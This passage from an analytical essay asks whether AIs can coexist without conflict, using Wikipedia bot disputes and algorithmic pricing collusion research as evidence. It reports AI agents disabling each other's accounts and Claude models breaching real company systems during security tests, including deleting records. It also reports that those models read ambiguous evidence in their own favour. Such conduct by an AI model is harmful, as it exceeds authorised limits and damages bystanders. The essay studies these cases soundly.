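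The bots in both pairs only repeated their edits, whereas the three Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment escalated to disabling each other's accounts. A more capable system can recognise that something is obstructing it, and can then look for a way around the obstacle or retaliate.

In a related dispute, Mathbot's lists linked to pages that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage linking to, and other bots kept changing the links. After two months and 17,500 words of argument, editors agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in ordinary articles and keep separate lists on the mathematics project's own pages. The settlement, negotiated by people rather than by the bots, gave both sides most of what they wanted.

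These cases suggest what an AI would need to know before treating an interruption as an attack. If the climate modeller stopped one of the prime finder's processes, the prime finder could check whether the process was stopped again after a restart, how quickly, and whether it had overrun its allotted time. The climate modeller's explanation would not be enough, because such explanations can be wrong. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries still described the edits as rescuing sources.

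### Programs that set prices

Rival sellers' pricing programs conflict more directly than Wikipedia's bots do, since a customer who buys from one seller usually doesn't buy from another. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that more than a third of the vendors of best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015. *Institutional AI* (2026) infers from the same research that much of the competition on Amazon is between bots.

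Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Their profits ended up between 70 and 90 per cent of the way from the level expected under ordinary competition to the level they would have earned by acting as a monopoly.

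To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this retaliation made the original cut unprofitable.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for retaliation in a similar market with four sellers. Each earns 0.20 per period if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all compete. A seller that undercuts the other three while they charge the monopoly price earns 0.34. If the others then compete for two periods before returning to the monopoly price, the undercutter earns 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50 over three periods, less than the 0.60 it would have earned by leaving its price alone. One period of retaliation would not be enough to make undercutting unprofitable,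 because the undercutter would earn 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42 over two periods, slightly more than the 0.40 from leaving its price alone.

This resembles a non-aggression equilibrium. Each seller could take its rivals' customers by cutting prices, but the threat of retaliation deters it. The retaliation is brief. Programs that experiment will sometimes cut prices by accident, and if retaliation were permanent, one accidental cut could end the equilibrium for good.

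Patience supports this kind of peace. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs care much less about future profits, the gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Patience had the opposite effect in Powell's model, where one side was losing strength. A seller that is undercut loses customers, but it is not permanently weakened and can retaliate later. Two AIs would be in a similar position if they could take only a few processors from each other at a time, but not if one could destroy the other in a single attack.

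The comparison with neutrality is imperfect because high prices also help the other seller. A shop that raises its price sends customers to its rival, so two shops that both keep prices high help each other. Economists call this tacit collusion, and in this respect it is closer to cooperation than to leaving each other alone.

### Whether the restraint is real

Prices can stay high even when sellers do not fear retaliation. Lee describes research in which the programs appeared to collude because they had not explored enough to discover that undercutting would be profitable. That kind of peace would end as soon as one program learned more, as it did among the apple-gathering agents that were peaceful for their first 900 episodes.

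The forced price cuts are good evidence against this explanation for the programs of Calvano and colleagues, but the evidence from newer programs is more mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning method that can reach high prices within 50,000 periods, whereas the earlier programs took about 850,000 with typical settings. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would be six months instead of eight years. But the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of Frick's simulations. Where punishment did not support the high prices, a cut would typically have gained only hundredths of a percent, so the high prices depended on that gain being overlooked or ignored.

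Pricing agents from different developers also behave differently. Lee had inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek set prices in four-seller markets for 200 periods without communicating. Four Claude sellers together earned 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers earned none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

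On average, mixing the models did not make markets significantly more competitive, though markets with one seller of each model were less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Among the other three models, Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned the least, because the others charged a few cents less and Gemini cut its price after a new undercut only about one time in five. An AI that rarely retaliates can therefore help prevent conflict and still lose resources to others. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem in Payne's nuclear games, where opponents exploited its restraint.

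### Who pays for the peace

Real markets show some of the same pattern. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how stations set prices, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to competitors. Margins (price minus costs) rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software.

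In a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, put the average increase in margins at about 15 per cent. In small markets where every station had adopted the software, margins rose by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had. Where all had adopted it, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits learned retaliation better than improved demand prediction, which should have helped isolated stations too.

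Stations that expected to raise their margins anyway might have been more likely to buy the software. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted. That helps, but the results could still be misleading if brands changed their wider strategy at the same time. The researchers also could not see which software each station used. If competitors bought the same product, its supplier may have coordinated their prices, which would make the stations less like independent AIs that had learned to leave each other alone.

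Drivers pay more when stations avoid undercutting each other. If a station's margin were 10 cents a litre, raising it by 40 per cent would add 2 euros to the price of a 50-litre tank. High prices can also stop some people from buying at all. In Lee's model market, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7 per cent under competition to 23.7 per cent at the monopoly price. Neutral AIs could harm outsiders in the same way. If the prime finder and the climate modeller both rented out spare processors, each might keep its price high to avoid starting a price war, and a third AI would have to pay more or go without.

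Preventing this harm could weaken the peace between AIs. Clark and Ershov note that most competition law targets explicit agreements, so sellers don't usually break it by separately adopting software that learns to keep prices high. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulations and flag those that punish price cuts. That seems sensible for petrol stations. But training AIs never to punish a rival might also remove what deters them from seizing each other's machines, unless the regulator distinguished retaliation for price cuts from retaliation for theft.

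### Harm to bystanders

Systems can also harm parties they have no dispute with. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The harm included deleted records at one company.

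Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents. It attributed the harm to recklessness and biased reasoning: the models kept pursuing the task even when doing so could hurt someone, and they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. This is a real case of the indifference Omohundro described.

These incidents are weaker evidence about neutral coexistence. The systems the models entered were not rival AIs, so the incidents do not show how a model would treat a neighbour that could retaliate. The models had also been told to break into a computer as part of the tests, so they were not choosing between attack and restraint as the prime finder would.

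The incidents are more informative about borders. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An AI that interprets unclear evidence in its own favour would more often treat a rival's machines as its own, so two such AIs would need a very clearly marked border between them.

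### Small tasks, owners and laws

Most of these systems have narrow tasks and few ways to interfere with each other. A bot that repairs links has nothing left to do when every link works, and more computers would not give it more links to repair. A pricing program's goal is more open-ended, since its owner would always like more profit, but the program may be able to change only a price. It has never disabled a competitor's pumps, but that is not evidence of whether it would if it could.

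People also supervise these bots. Geiger and Halfaker argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer together, because the developer answers complaints and fixes mistakes. On the English Wikipedia, a committee approves each bot for a specific task, and any administrator can block one that malfunctions. In every real conflict Geiger and Halfaker examined, editors had already found and resolved the problem. Wikipedia's low rate of conflict is therefore good evidence that supervised bots can coexist, but weak evidence about AIs that have no supervisor or whose owners want them to fight.

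Finally, all the owners are subject to laws that they did not have to negotiate with each other. A petrol company that damaged a rival's pumps would face the police and the courts, so competing stations do not have to deter such attacks themselves. They have to rely on their own retaliation only when the harmful act is legal, such as cutting prices to win a neighbour's customers.
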